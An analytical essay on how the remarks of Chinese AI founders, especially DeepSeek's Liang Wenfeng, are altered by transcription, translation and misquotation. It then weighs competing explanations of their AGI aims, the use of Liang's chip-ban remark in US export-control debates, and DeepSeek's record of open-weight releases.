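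One added word changes how Liang appears to define his goal. In the afternoon version, a model that can learn continually will be able to do everything humans can do. The evening version says "almost everything", while the Tencent text agrees with the afternoon version. If DeepSeek one day announces that it has reached this stage, a critic could quote the stricter afternoon wording and a defender the looser evening wording, both from the same newspaper on the same day.

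Editing has also changed how confident a remark sounds. In 李 and 温's text, Liang says that if the AI era produces many trillion-level companies, he thinks DeepSeek is one of them. In 别处发生, he says it would be very good if DeepSeek were one of them, with part of the "if" in brackets, which suggests that an editor added it. Without the audio, nobody can tell whether he was making a forecast or expressing a wish, so the line is poor evidence of how ambitious he is.

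Other changes affect what a reader can infer about the occasion. Huxiu's text opens with a broken sentence about colleagues. The version from 格隆汇, which is labelled complete, instead has Liang's name and the greeting "Welcome, investors". If an editor added the greeting to tidy the text, the change removed a clue that staff may also have been listening.

林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, made a larger mistake about the meeting's timing. The Hangzhou newspaper report describes the meeting as recent, places it when DeepSeek was starting its second funding round, and explains Liang's message as a response to the money markets of late 2026. The meeting had taken place in May, during the first round, so Liang cannot have been responding to those conditions.

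### Figures, owners and units

The Tencent text contains several estimates of how far DeepSeek or China is behind the United States, and a reader could choose any of them. Liang first says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12. Next he says that, put simply, China is two years behind while using a twentieth of America's computing power. In his next remark he puts the lag at one to two years, and adds that he would like to shrink it to six months, or three.

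People often correct themselves aloud like this, and a transcript loses the tone of voice that would show a listener which figure is final. 凤凰网科技 chose 12 to 18 months. 别处发生 and 林 left out every estimate of the present lag and kept only the targets of six and three months, which a careless reader could mistake for the current lag. A fair paraphrase is that Liang thought the lag was between six months and two years, and most often put it at a year or more.

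According to the summary on Huxiu's page, DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" chips, but the page's description, the short text written for search engines, attributes the same figure to the whole of China. 凤凰网科技 prints the number without saying whose computing power it describes. The summary must be right, since a national total of 20,000 is hard to reconcile with Liang's statement that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its latest chips to DeepSeek alone and more to larger companies.

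Digital Citizen's English article *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* adds a number to the letter "H", crediting DeepSeek with the equivalent of roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100s. Liang may have meant the H100, since it is the usual yardstick. But Nvidia also made weaker H chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, which can do only about 15% as much of the arithmetic used in training. That difference is far too large for a translation to specify "H100" without noting the ambiguity.

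Money brings a simpler trap. Chinese counts large sums in yi (亿), a unit of 100 million for which English has no word. DeepSeek's first outside round was 500 yi yuan:

500 × 100 million = 50 billion

An English page from 36Kr gave this as 500 billion yuan, ten times too much. The reported dollar value, US$7.4 billion, is about 50 billion yuan. Machine translation does not always make this error. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese article that the newsletter Sinocism published in an English translation by Anthropic's Claude with human editing, gives both the 50 billion yuan and the company's valuation of 367.5 billion correctly. The headline of CoinEx's page on the same round got the currency wrong, reporting that Liang was investing 20 billion dollars rather than 20 billion yuan.

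### Two translations of one answer

The July 2024 interview with Waves (暗涌) is safer to rely on, because translations can be checked against the outlet's Chinese text. Two English translations have circulated widely. ChinaTalk published the earlier one. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) appeared on 27 January 2025, a week after the R1 model came out, and the American magazine Monthly Review reposted it on its website.

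Waves asked Liang what would protect DeepSeek from competitors if it gave its innovations away. The table shows part of his answer in a close translation from the Chinese, beside the two published versions.

| Chinese, rendered closely | ChinaTalk | The China Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-sourcing and publishing papers lose us nothing | They "do not cost us anything" | They "don't result in significant losses" |
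| Open source is more like a cultural act than a commercial one | "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" | "cultural, not just commercial" |
| Giving is an extra honour | Contributing "earns us respect" | "Giving back is an honor" |
| A company that does this also has cultural appeal | "a cultural attraction" | "it attracts talent" |

The second row matters most. In Chinese, Liang plays down the commercial side of openness. In The China Academy's version, he grants that openness is commercial but says it is also cultural. A reader deciding whether DeepSeek releases its models out of conviction or for business reasons would get different evidence from each translation. The wording in the last row also favours the business explanation, because "attracts talent" names a practical benefit that Liang left vague, which is the translator's reasonable guess at his meaning.

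ChinaTalk's translation is closer to the Chinese here, and again where Liang refuses to go closed source. After refusing, he said that it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem *first* (先). ChinaTalk keeps "first" and The China Academy drops it. The refusal itself is not conditional on the ecosystem, so "first" is too little evidence that the promise was temporary. The word still matters when weighing the promise, because a suspicious reader could take it as a hint that DeepSeek might reconsider once the ecosystem existed.

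The Chinese bu hui (不会) in that refusal can express either a decision or a prediction, much as "won't" can in English. Liang was answering a question about a choice that was his to make, so a decision is the natural reading.

After remarking that OpenAI is not a god, Liang said it cannot (不可能) always be out in front. The China Academy translates this more accurately, as "can't lead forever", while ChinaTalk weakens it to "won't necessarily". But The China Academy's introduction calls R1 an "inference model" instead of a "reasoning model". The Chinese word tuili (推理) can mean either reasoning or inference, which is the everyday running of a finished model. Every language model performs inference, so the mistranslation hides what was new about R1.

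Even a quotation in Chinese may be a translation. Xinmin Weekly's feature of February 2025 quotes Liang as saying that Silicon Valley was surprised to see a Chinese company that was "not just a follower" (不仅仅是跟随者) join the competition as an innovator. The phrase is missing from Waves' original Chinese text, but The China Academy's English translation has "not just a follower" at the same point. A heading in the feature also matches The China Academy's heading about originality and "not just time" rather than the Chinese original. The magazine appears to have translated Liang's words back into Chinese from the English.

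Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in English, but Waves quoted him in Chinese on the gifted people at DeepSeek. ChinaTalk translated the Chinese phrase back into English as "unfathomable geniuses" in one place and "inscrutable wizards" in another, both in quotation marks, though at most one can be his original wording.

Translation has also made Liang's views in the leaked transcript sound more absolute. In ChinaTalk's English version, he calls world models (AI systems that simulate how surroundings change) "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. In 别处发生's version, he says they do not have much to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and in the Tencent text, he says they are not the most important thing at this stage. If DeepSeek began work on world models in 2027, that would contradict the English version but not the Tencent one.

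### Words with a disputed meaning

The usual Chinese phrase for AGI, tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), is ambiguous because tongyong means "general" or "for common use". The phrase can mean AGI in the full sense, or just AI that serves many purposes, as today's chatbots do.

State documents often don't make clear whether tongyong rengong zhineng means "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". The official summary of an April 2023 meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the technology's development but did not define the term. In measures issued the following month, Beijing's city government treated large models as an example of the technology and asked for uses in fields such as government services and medicine. "General-purpose AI" suits that document better. A translator who writes "AGI" throughout makes the city appear to be planning for human-level machines, when much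 of the text concerns computing power, data and applications.

Founders often avoid the Chinese phrase. In the Chinese texts of the 2024 interview and the leaked meeting, Liang uses the English letters AGI. Newspapers then add the Chinese phrase in brackets, as 林 and the second National Business Daily version do, which restores an ambiguity his wording had reduced. Yu's introduction to the 2023 interview said DeepSeek would work on "real human-level" AI, which supports the demanding reading.

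The abbreviation "AGI" is not always precise either. In 李 and 温's text, Liang refers to the current generation of "AGI, AI technology". He may be using "AGI" loosely for today's models or correcting himself mid-phrase. He uses the term more strictly in 凤凰网科技's digest, where he says Chinese models might be able to substitute for foreign ones this year, but that this would still not be AGI.

One passage that appears to be about AGI may be about embodied intelligence (具身智能), meaning AI that controls robots. In The Low Down's version, Liang says that once researchers solve continual learning, "general intelligence becomes easy", whereas building it by hand now would take a great deal of data and labour. Elsewhere in the meeting he gives a fixed order: continual learning, then models that improve themselves, then embodied intelligence. In that order, the earlier steps make robotics easy, and robotics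 is also notorious for needing data that people collect by hand. In the Tencent text, he also says that "world models and intelligence" are not the priority at this stage, which would be an absurd remark for him unless the word "embodied" has dropped out. The software or the clean-up probably replaced "embodied" with "general" in the Low Down passage, in which case Liang never made the bold claim about AGI that English readers see.

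Kaiyuan (开源) is the ordinary Chinese term for "open source". In software it has traditionally meant publishing the code that programmers write, so that others can study and change it. For AI models it usually means releasing the weights, often without the training data, under licences that differ in what they permit. People other than founders also use the word this way. *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025), an article in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences by a member of its software institute, describes DeepSeek's full range of releases as kaiyuan. Liang's refusal to go closed source is best understood in the same sense. He promised to keep releasing models, and withholding the training data would not break that promise. At the meeting he also said, more specifically, that the models DeepSeek releases are the same as the ones it runs for its own customers.

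Kezhi (克制) means restraint or self-control. In English writing about AI, "restraint" tends to suggest holding back from building something dangerous. Liang's restraint concerned profit, users and side projects, and he saw it as a way to reach AGI, so it has nothing to do with slowing down. In Huxiu's text, he calls it both a celüe (策略), which is closer to a tactic, and a zhanlüe (战略), or grand strategy. English translators use "strategy" for both.

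Yuanjing (愿景) is the standard business word for a company's vision, and "vision" in English suggests a written statement. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had never written its yuanjing down and that each employee might understand it differently. Outsiders therefore have only his description of an attitude to hold the company to. The word is also easy to mishear. In Huxiu's version, restraint improves the odds of AGI "in the long run" (长远). In the same place, 别处发生 has 远景, also romanized yuanjing, which means a distant prospect and differs from 愿景 only in the tone of its first syllable.

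Liang's best-known line on the subject is that a vision is what you do, not what you say. In Huxiu's text, he paraphrases Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, and admits that he has forgotten Welch's exact words. The 别处发生 text keeps the attribution to Welch but omits the admission. The Tencent text omits both, so the line reads as Liang's own.

### False quotations and shared names

A headline can misquote a founder even when the article below it is sound. The China Academy's interview carries the headline "We're done following", in quotation marks, but Liang does not say this in the text. He said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. That describes a need, whereas the headline implies that DeepSeek has already met it. The title of the documentary *OpenAI is Not God* is close to something he said, but as a title it sounds like a challenge to a rival. He said it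 mildly, after being asked whether progress was slowing, and had just told Waves that the whole industry was developing as expected.

林 quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek has only one main line, AGI, and that everything else is a by-product. 别处发生 used "DeepSeek has only one main line" as a heading, and Liang did call products by-products of the work on AGI. But the combined sentence does not appear in the other versions, and it looks like an editor's summary presented as a direct quotation.

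Some statements attributed to founders are outright forgeries. In late January 2025, as R1 was making Liang famous, a modest reply to praise from the game developer Feng Ji circulated under Liang's name, and Chinese media reported that it was fake. On 6 February DeepSeek warned the public about impostor accounts and listed its only official ones, on WeChat, Xiaohongshu and X. It also disowned anything other accounts published in the name of the company or its leaders.

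姚's article helps explain why such fakes work. Many people who saw the 2026 PDF felt that it was "very Liang Wenfeng" before they knew where it came from. 姚 traces this to a pattern in Liang's two interviews, in which he makes the goal enormous and himself small. A forger or a chatbot can copy that pattern. Investing institutions vouched for the PDF, which is better evidence than its style, since the fake reply was also in character.

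Readers can also attribute a real document to the wrong speaker. On 26 January 2025 the investor Li Guangmi gathered dozens of researchers and investors to discuss DeepSeek. An English text of their conclusions, *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (2025), is posted on a text-sharing site under the name "DeepSeek interview". It contains outsiders' opinions, but anyone who trusts the label could quote them as the company's own.

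The remaining confusion is over names. The China Academy's translation renders the outlet's name, 暗涌, as "An Yong", and Monthly Review's site lists An Yong as the author, as if it were a person. Digital Citizen calls Liang "Wenfeng", taking his given name for a surname, and 华尔街见闻's summary writes his given name with the wrong feng, 峰 instead of 锋.

The chief executive of Zhipu and the founder of the technology media company GeekPark are both named Zhang Peng, written with the same characters (张鹏), and readers can tell them apart only by their employers. GeekPark's Zhang often interviews people in the AI industry, so a search for "Zhang Peng on AGI" can turn up a journalist's opinion.

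Chinese characters do distinguish the two researchers named Yao Shunyu. 姚顺雨 moved from OpenAI to Tencent, and 姚顺宇 left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. Both studied at Tsinghua, and their names are identical in English and in Mandarin pronunciation. Tencent's Yao said at the AGI-Next conference that OpenAI was probably still the most likely source of the next big change in method. If a writer attributed that remark to the other Yao, readers would think a Google researcher was praising a competitor.

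### A short check before quoting

1. Find the earliest Chinese text, and establish whether it comes from a published interview, a recording or a machine transcript.
2. Read the question and the whole answer, and take nothing from a headline or summary alone.
3. Compare a second version. If both contain the same odd mistake, treat them as one source.
4. Recalculate the figures. Dividing a number of yi by ten gives billions. Then check the currency and whose figure it is.
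5. Confirm the speaker's employer and the Chinese characters of the name.
6. If the point depends on one doubtful word, paraphrase it and state the doubt, or leave it out.

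## Competing explanations of what the founders want

Even when a founder's words reach English readers intact, analysts disagree about why he said them. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* cites Zhang Peng's explanation, given shortly before Zhipu listed, of how AI would reach human-level intelligence. Zhang thought developers would build a "brain" that understands language and images, give it hands and feet, and let it learn from the results of acting in the physical world. Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, concedes that sceptics may dismiss this as hype because Zhipu was about to sell shares.

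At least four explanations fit Zhang's words. He may believe them; several senior Chinese scientists hold similar views. He may have wanted to impress recruits and investors. He may have been echoing a government that wants AI in robots and factories. Or he may have been making the best of China's shortage of advanced chips, since a route to AGI through robots would suit a country that lacks them but has many factories.

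### Sincere belief in AGI

The case that the founders are sincere rests mainly on Liang. In its August 2026 commentary on the leaked investor meeting, ChinaTalk wrote that he "sincerely holds a specific and highly personalized worldview". On this reading, Liang thinks that machines that can learn by themselves will inevitably become generally intelligent, and that no other problem is worth solving now. ChinaTalk finds his conviction hard to doubt because he has put so much of his own money behind it, though that money also bought him control of the company.

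Two of Liang's admissions to investors are better evidence. He said he and his team did not yet know how to build a model that keeps learning, the step his whole plan depends on. He also said that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little work into them, but had kept them because their users were loyal. A founder who only wanted to raise money would have had reason to keep quiet about both.

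Wanning Sun, a professor of media at the University of Technology Sydney, had reached a similar view in February 2025, in UTS:ACRI's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*. Sun thought Liang wanted to innovate and to shake the leaders of China's AI industry out of their habits. Liang did not seem in a hurry to make money, though Sun pointed out that he was already a billionaire. Sun relied on Liang's interviews with Waves, while ChinaTalk relied mostly on the leaked meeting. Their agreement therefore mainly shows that Liang describes himself consistently.

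Other writers doubt that China is pursuing AGI in earnest. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the idea of a US–China race to AGI powerful but misleading. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, but also concluded that founders like Liang and Yang "dream of AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) found that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, and named Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. These sceptics dispute the idea of a national race, and most of what they say is compatible with ChinaTalk's reading of Liang.

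A later essay in The Wire China replied to the sceptics after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Zhipu released GLM-5.2. It criticised analysts for treating Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that Chinese labs were not aiming for the frontier. The two models are good evidence that the labs were aiming for the frontier but weak evidence of a belief in AGI, because a company that only wanted customers would also try to build the best model it could.

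The staged debate included an earlier remark by Robin Li, the head of Baidu, that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. If a prominent Chinese chief executive could say this, founders did not have to talk about AGI, and the choice to do so is some evidence of what they want.

The main weakness of the sincerity explanation is that Liang's beliefs are also convenient for him. ChinaTalk notes that he does not sound like a man racing against time, and that someone who is behind has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. His sincerity may also be a poor guide to what happens next. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's people seemed from their interviews to be "smart, curious researchers" but were beholden to an authoritarian government.

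### Recruitment and branding

Few analysts think AGI talk is only marketing, but Qian thinks marketing is a large part of it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian remarks that AGI in that setting is purely a business buzzword. Qian's article on self-improvement lists commercial positioning first among the reasons Chinese AI companies and scientists talk about AGI.

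DeepSeek uses the term AGI to recruit. In one job advertisement, it called AGI "the violent beauty of model x data x computing power", according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) by Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank. When Waves asked Liang in 2024 how DeepSeek remained researchers' first choice while avoiding publicity, he replied, in ChinaTalk's translation, that the best people are drawn to the hardest problems and that DeepSeek was working on them. Sun adds that Liang pays his staff extremely well, so he does not rely on the mission alone.

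A founder choosing his words only to please Chinese investors might well have talked about applications rather than AGI. Around the start of 2024 the investor Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI delusional, and he softened only in February 2025, when he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

A more serious objection is that researchers soon find out whether a slogan is true. Those hired to work on AGI but assigned to a shopping assistant can leave for a competitor and tell their friends why. A founder who talks about AGI mainly to recruit researchers may therefore have to fund real AGI research to keep them. While the money lasts, an outsider would have trouble distinguishing that founder from one who sincerely wants to build AGI.

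### Adaptation to political expectations

Qian also gives the clearest account of how politics shapes the way people in Chinese AI talk. Scientists who want human-level AI present it in the government's terms, for example by arguing that AGI would help manufacturing or the management of public data. State-backed labs interpret the official "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, broadly enough to cover AGI research.

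ChinaTalk applies a milder version to Liang. In its view, he has partly settled into the role of national champion, and it cites phrases such as "historic mission" in his remarks about breaking China's dependence on foreign chips. It sees him as valuing alignment with Beijing on technological independence but preferring not to be a visible part of a national project. Sun, writing before the meeting, saw even less politics in Liang and thought someone listening to his interviews would be unlikely to conclude that he wanted to be the poster child for nation-building.

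AGI was an odd subject for Liang to choose in 2023 and 2024 if he wanted to please officials, because government policy then favoured practical applications. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate joked that "AI+" meant AI plus anything except AGI. But the timing does not entirely rule out a political motive. Yu's first interview with Liang, in which Liang said DeepSeek would "do AGI", appeared in May 2023, weeks after the Politburo had used the Chinese phrase that can mean AGI. High-Flyer's purchase of about 10,000 chips in 2021 is harder to explain as a response to that meeting, because it came two years earlier.

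Talking about AGI has since become less politically risky. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring pathways towards AGI. As Qian points out, it lists general-purpose large models separately, which makes the stronger meaning of the phrase more likely. A founder who mentions AGI now is repeating official language, so his words are weaker evidence of what he believes than they would have been in 2024.

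A match between a founder's language and the state's does not show who borrowed from whom. Qian traces several phrases in the plan to scientists who had used them first. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical world. He briefed a Politburo study session in April 2025.

### Making a virtue of necessity

The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Allen quotes at length, argued that Chinese companies became efficient as "a direct response" to American export restrictions. Her argument explains their engineering, but it extends easily to their statements. A company that cannot buy enough chips may praise efficiency because it has no alternative. Brookings agrees that necessity partly drives the Chinese approach and adds government policy as a second cause.

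At AGI-Next, Alibaba's Lin Junyang said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that people short of computing power have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together, while the very rich have little incentive to do so. Qian suggests that scarcity also affects labs' theories of AGI. Chinese labs have a reason to favour accounts in which robots and physical data matter more than computing power, and in which progress is slow enough for China's chip supply to improve.

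Allen makes three objections to Angela Zhang's argument. First, all leading AI companies, including American ones, were already trying to become more efficient, and High-Flyer had worked on faster computing before the controls existed. Second, China might have advanced even further without the controls. Third, Nvidia sold the chips it could not sell to China to other customers, mostly in the United States. Only the first objection bears on motive, because the others concern whether the policy helped America. Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was already falling about fourfold a year, and argued that DeepSeek was at best keeping up with that trend.

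Necessity does explain the kind of efficiency DeepSeek achieved. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow connections between them. Nvidia had slowed those connections in the H800 to comply with the first export controls.

However, the explanation fits Liang's statements less well. Someone making a virtue of necessity would play down the shortage. Liang did tell Waves that more investment does not produce more innovation, but he had just complained about the chip bans. In 2026 he told investors that computing power explained every difference between Chinese and American AI.

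### What each explanation predicts

The explanations become testable when a company's circumstances change. The predictions below are inferences from each motive taken alone.

| Explanation | Money runs short | Advanced chips become plentiful | Officials turn against AGI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Cuts products before long-term research | Gives research first call on the new chips | Continues the research quietly, perhaps under another name |
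| Recruitment and branding | Cuts the research but keeps the slogan | Gives paying customers first call on them | Keeps the slogan as long as it attracts recruits and investors |
| Political adaptation | Seeks state money and the projects that come with it | Goes on buying Chinese chips if officials want that | Drops both the slogan and the research |
| Virtue of necessity | Praises thrift more than before | Stops praising thrift and trains models as large as its rivals' | Changes little |

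A believer in AGI would also train larger models if he could get the chips, so larger models alone would not distinguish belief from necessity. Better evidence would be whether he kept arguing for efficiency once he no longer needed it.

Founders are more likely to have mixed motives than a single one, partly because of how people choose where to work. In the version of the investor meeting labelled complete, Liang says that DeepSeek's first few dozen employees never thought about listing the company, and that anyone who had would not have joined. A founder who talks about AGI attracts people who care about it, and must then keep talking about it to retain them, whatever he first believed. Circumstances can also change what a person sincerely believes. Qian concludes that shortage, official priorities and real conviction have probably developed together in China.

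A founder's conduct can still show which motive prevails when two conflict. For example, he might turn down profitable business because it would use chips his researchers wanted, or keep defending AGI research to officials who had asked for applications. Raising money, hiring researchers and speaking of AGI in the same month would be much weaker evidence, because all four motives would lead him to do this.

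Chip supply has already created one such conflict. Washington relaxed its controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing then limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. A company that cared only about research would want the foreign chips, while one that cared only about official favour would buy from Huawei. If the leaked transcript is accurate, DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support Chinese hardware, and also obtained "noncompliant" chips. This suggests that it will make some sacrifices to stay on good terms with the state, but will not leave its research short of chips.

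The column about money is still largely untested for DeepSeek. In 2025 Sun wondered how long Liang could afford his idealism, but investors have since offered him more money than he wanted.

### The chip-ban remark and its uses

Liang told Waves in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is his best-known comment on American policy, but the interviewer had asked about financing and mentioned a rumoured stock-market listing, so Liang was comparing two constraints on his company.

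The remark soon entered the American debate. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published on 6 January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that export controls appeared to be working, because the head of a leading Chinese AI company had recently called the chip embargo his main obstacle. They did not name him, but the description fits Liang. They wanted the new Trump administration to close loopholes in the controls. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

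Later that month, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American AI companies. This is in tension with how he had used Liang's complaint a few weeks earlier. He could reconcile the two by saying that the controls would hurt mainly in the future, and a footnote to the second essay does predict that they will widen the gap in chips. But then the complaint was weak evidence that the controls had already slowed Liang down.

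In March 2025 Allen quoted the remark in full and named Liang. He used it to show that the controls were hurting DeepSeek, which is a fair reading. However, his heading states that Liang had described them as the greatest challenge for his company "and the wider Chinese AI ecosystem", while Liang's sentence was about DeepSeek. Allen also reports Liang as saying that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In the Waves interview, Liang gives similar figures but a different cause. He estimated a twofold disadvantage in model structure and training methods and another twofold disadvantage in the use of data:

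2 × 2 = 4

If Allen meant this passage, he turned a comment about Chinese engineering into one about American policy. The two problems do make each other worse, since a lab that needs four times the computing power is held back more when it cannot buy chips.

In September 2025, FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* stated that "Chinese tech founders", in the plural, had named export controls, "not money or engineers", as the main brake on their progress. FDD is a Washington think tank whose China programme Pottinger chairs. The passage does not name the founders, so it may refer to others besides Liang. But the words "or engineers" are not in Liang's answer, and earlier in the interview he had said almost the opposite. Asked about the cost of innovation, he said that China did not lack capital, but did lack confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

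Sun built an argument on that earlier answer and left out the chips. Someone who had read only Sun would think that habits of mind held Chinese AI back, while FDD alone would leave the impression that Washington did. Liang had raised both issues in one conversation. He said that Chinese companies rarely attempted original research because they lacked confidence, and that chips were the obstacle for a company already attempting it.

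Amodei returned to the theme at Davos in January 2026, when he opposed selling H200 chips to China. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said that the heads of Chinese AI companies explicitly blame the embargo for holding them back. By then it was more reasonable to attribute this view to more than one company, because researchers from rival Chinese companies had said similar things at AGI-Next ten days earlier.

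Taken alone, the 2024 sentence supports only the conclusion that DeepSeek wanted more advanced chips than it could get and considered this a bigger problem than money. It does not show how much the shortage delayed the company or whether the delay was worth the costs to the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but argues against relying on them because they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong and cheap model. FDD and Chatham House could both accept everything Liang said and still disagree.

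The meaning of such complaints has also changed since 2024. Beijing now restricts imports of foreign chips, so a founder who says he cannot get them may be describing his own government's policy as well as America's.

### When silence is informative

ChinaTalk noted that nobody at the four-hour investor meeting raised the dangers of AGI, and suggested that Liang might be less worried than others about where the race leads. The "might" is needed because silence is evidence that a speaker isn't worried only if a worried speaker would probably have mentioned the concern on that occasion.

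Some invented figures show how much the occasion matters. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a founder is worried about AGI and that he is not. At an investor meeting, 80% of worried founders and 98% of unworried ones might say nothing about it. The probability that a silent founder is worried is then:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45

At a public hearing on AI safety, perhaps 5% of worried founders and 50% of unworried ones would avoid the subject. The same calculation gives:

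(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

Silence at the hearing would almost settle the question, while silence at the investor meeting barely changes the odds.

The record also has to be complete. If the full Chinese text can be trusted on this point, Liang did not discuss what AGI might do to people, and no investor asked about it. The investors' silence suggests that the subject did not affect their decision to invest.

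The omission in DeepSeek's mission statement is more revealing, because a company writes one to set out its purpose and can include whatever it likes. ChinaTalk observed in its introduction to the Waves interview that the statement is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, and mentions neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. Together with the meeting, this is fair evidence that DeepSeek says little about danger when it explains itself, but it does not show that people there never think about it.

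In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. In November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told a conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should warn the public about the risks. His speech refutes the idea that DeepSeek's staff see no dangers in AGI, although he was speaking about jobs and society rather than a loss of human control.

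Zhipu has said more about AI safety. Under Zhang Peng, it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to set limits on the risks they would accept from their models. Tang Jie has said Zhipu's work includes "superalignment", research on keeping AI under control once it is more capable than people. Both are public positions that a company might adopt for its reputation, so they are better evidence that Zhipu's leaders know the arguments for worrying about AI than that they are worried themselves.

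Yang has raised the dangers of AI and largely dismissed them. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his AGI-Next talk, he said that fear must not halt progress. He had evidently thought about the dangers and decided they were no reason to stop, but a reader who knew him only from an investor presentation might have concluded that he had never considered them.

Sceptics can make the same mistake about AGI itself if they assume that a lab that rarely mentions it is not working towards it. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, which its peers regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American labs treat this kind of automation as a step towards AI that improves itself. MiniMax did not mention self-improvement, but Qian does not think it was hiding anything, because automating software work is worthwhile whatever a company believes about AGI.

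## Promises of openness compared with later releases

Promises about openness are easier to check than what a founder leaves unsaid, because anyone can look for a model's weights online and read the licence. The main difficulty is that openness comes in degrees. A company can release its small models but keep its best one closed, sell access for a few weeks before releasing the weights, or publish the weights under a licence that limits how large businesses may use them.

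### Liang's refusal and DeepSeek's releases

Liang told Waves in July 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed source, after explaining why secrecy would not help it. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that closed source protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learned by doing the research. He later added that there are no secrets in technology, but that copying it takes time and money. By this reasoning, DeepSeek loses little by publishing its work, whatever it charges for access.

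The table follows the release list that DeepSeek (2026) keeps for developers, with the licences added.

| Date | Model | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|
| September and December 2024 | V2.5 | Open, DeepSeek's own licence |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | Website only |
| December 2024 | V3 | Open, DeepSeek's own licence |
| January 2025 | R1 | Open, MIT licence |
| March to December 2025 | Updates to V3 and R1, then V3.1 and V3.2 | Open, MIT licence |
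| April 2026 | V4 preview | Open, MIT licence |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro, finished version | Launch notice does not mention weights |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Announced as an online service |
| September and October 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Open, MIT licence |

DeepSeek's licences became looser after Liang's promise. Its own licence had allowed commercial use but banned some applications, including military ones. For R1, DeepSeek adopted the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. It also allowed others to train their models on R1's output. The MIT licence covers V4.1-Flash and its October update, according to DeepSeek's download page. Liang had promised only to stay open, so DeepSeek could have tightened its terms without breaking that promise.

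The entries without weights do not amount to a broken promise. R1-Lite-Preview was an early version of R1, and DeepSeek released R1's weights two months later. V4-Flash-Vision-Exp was an image experiment, and DeepSeek opened a model that handles images three weeks later. The finished V4-Pro is the least certain entry, because the launch notice covers only the app, paid access and prices. But a closed DeepSeek flagship would have been major news. Three weeks after the notice, 王 (2026) singled out DeepSeek as still giving its models away on the loosest terms, in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, a column about Chinese labs that were starting to charge for their models. On this evidence, Liang has kept his promise for more than two years.

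### Why Liang says openness costs nothing

At the leaked investor meeting in May 2026, according to the text from 李 and 温, Liang put the company's vision ahead of commercial benefit and said openness had no effect on DeepSeek's business as long as its profit stayed modest. He was talking about hosts, companies that download the finished model and sell access to it on their own machines, whereas in 2024 he had been talking about rivals who copy DeepSeek's methods.

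His argument starts from the price. DeepSeek charges enough for newly bought equipment to pay for itself in ten months, which Liang equated with a sixfold return. If DeepSeek's equipment cost for a given amount of work is 1, its price is therefore about 6. A host gets the model free but runs it less efficiently, and Liang mentioned a figure of twenty times cost. If he meant that the host's cost is 20, it must charge at least 20 to break even, which is more than three times DeepSeek's price:

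20 / 6 ≈ 3.3

Customers looking for the cheapest access stay with DeepSeek, so releasing the weights loses it no sales.

If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold return and charged 100, a host with costs of 20 could charge 30 and still make a profit of 10. DeepSeek would then have to cut its price, lose customers or stop releasing weights. Releasing weights costs DeepSeek nothing only while its price stays below the lowest price at which an outside host can make money.

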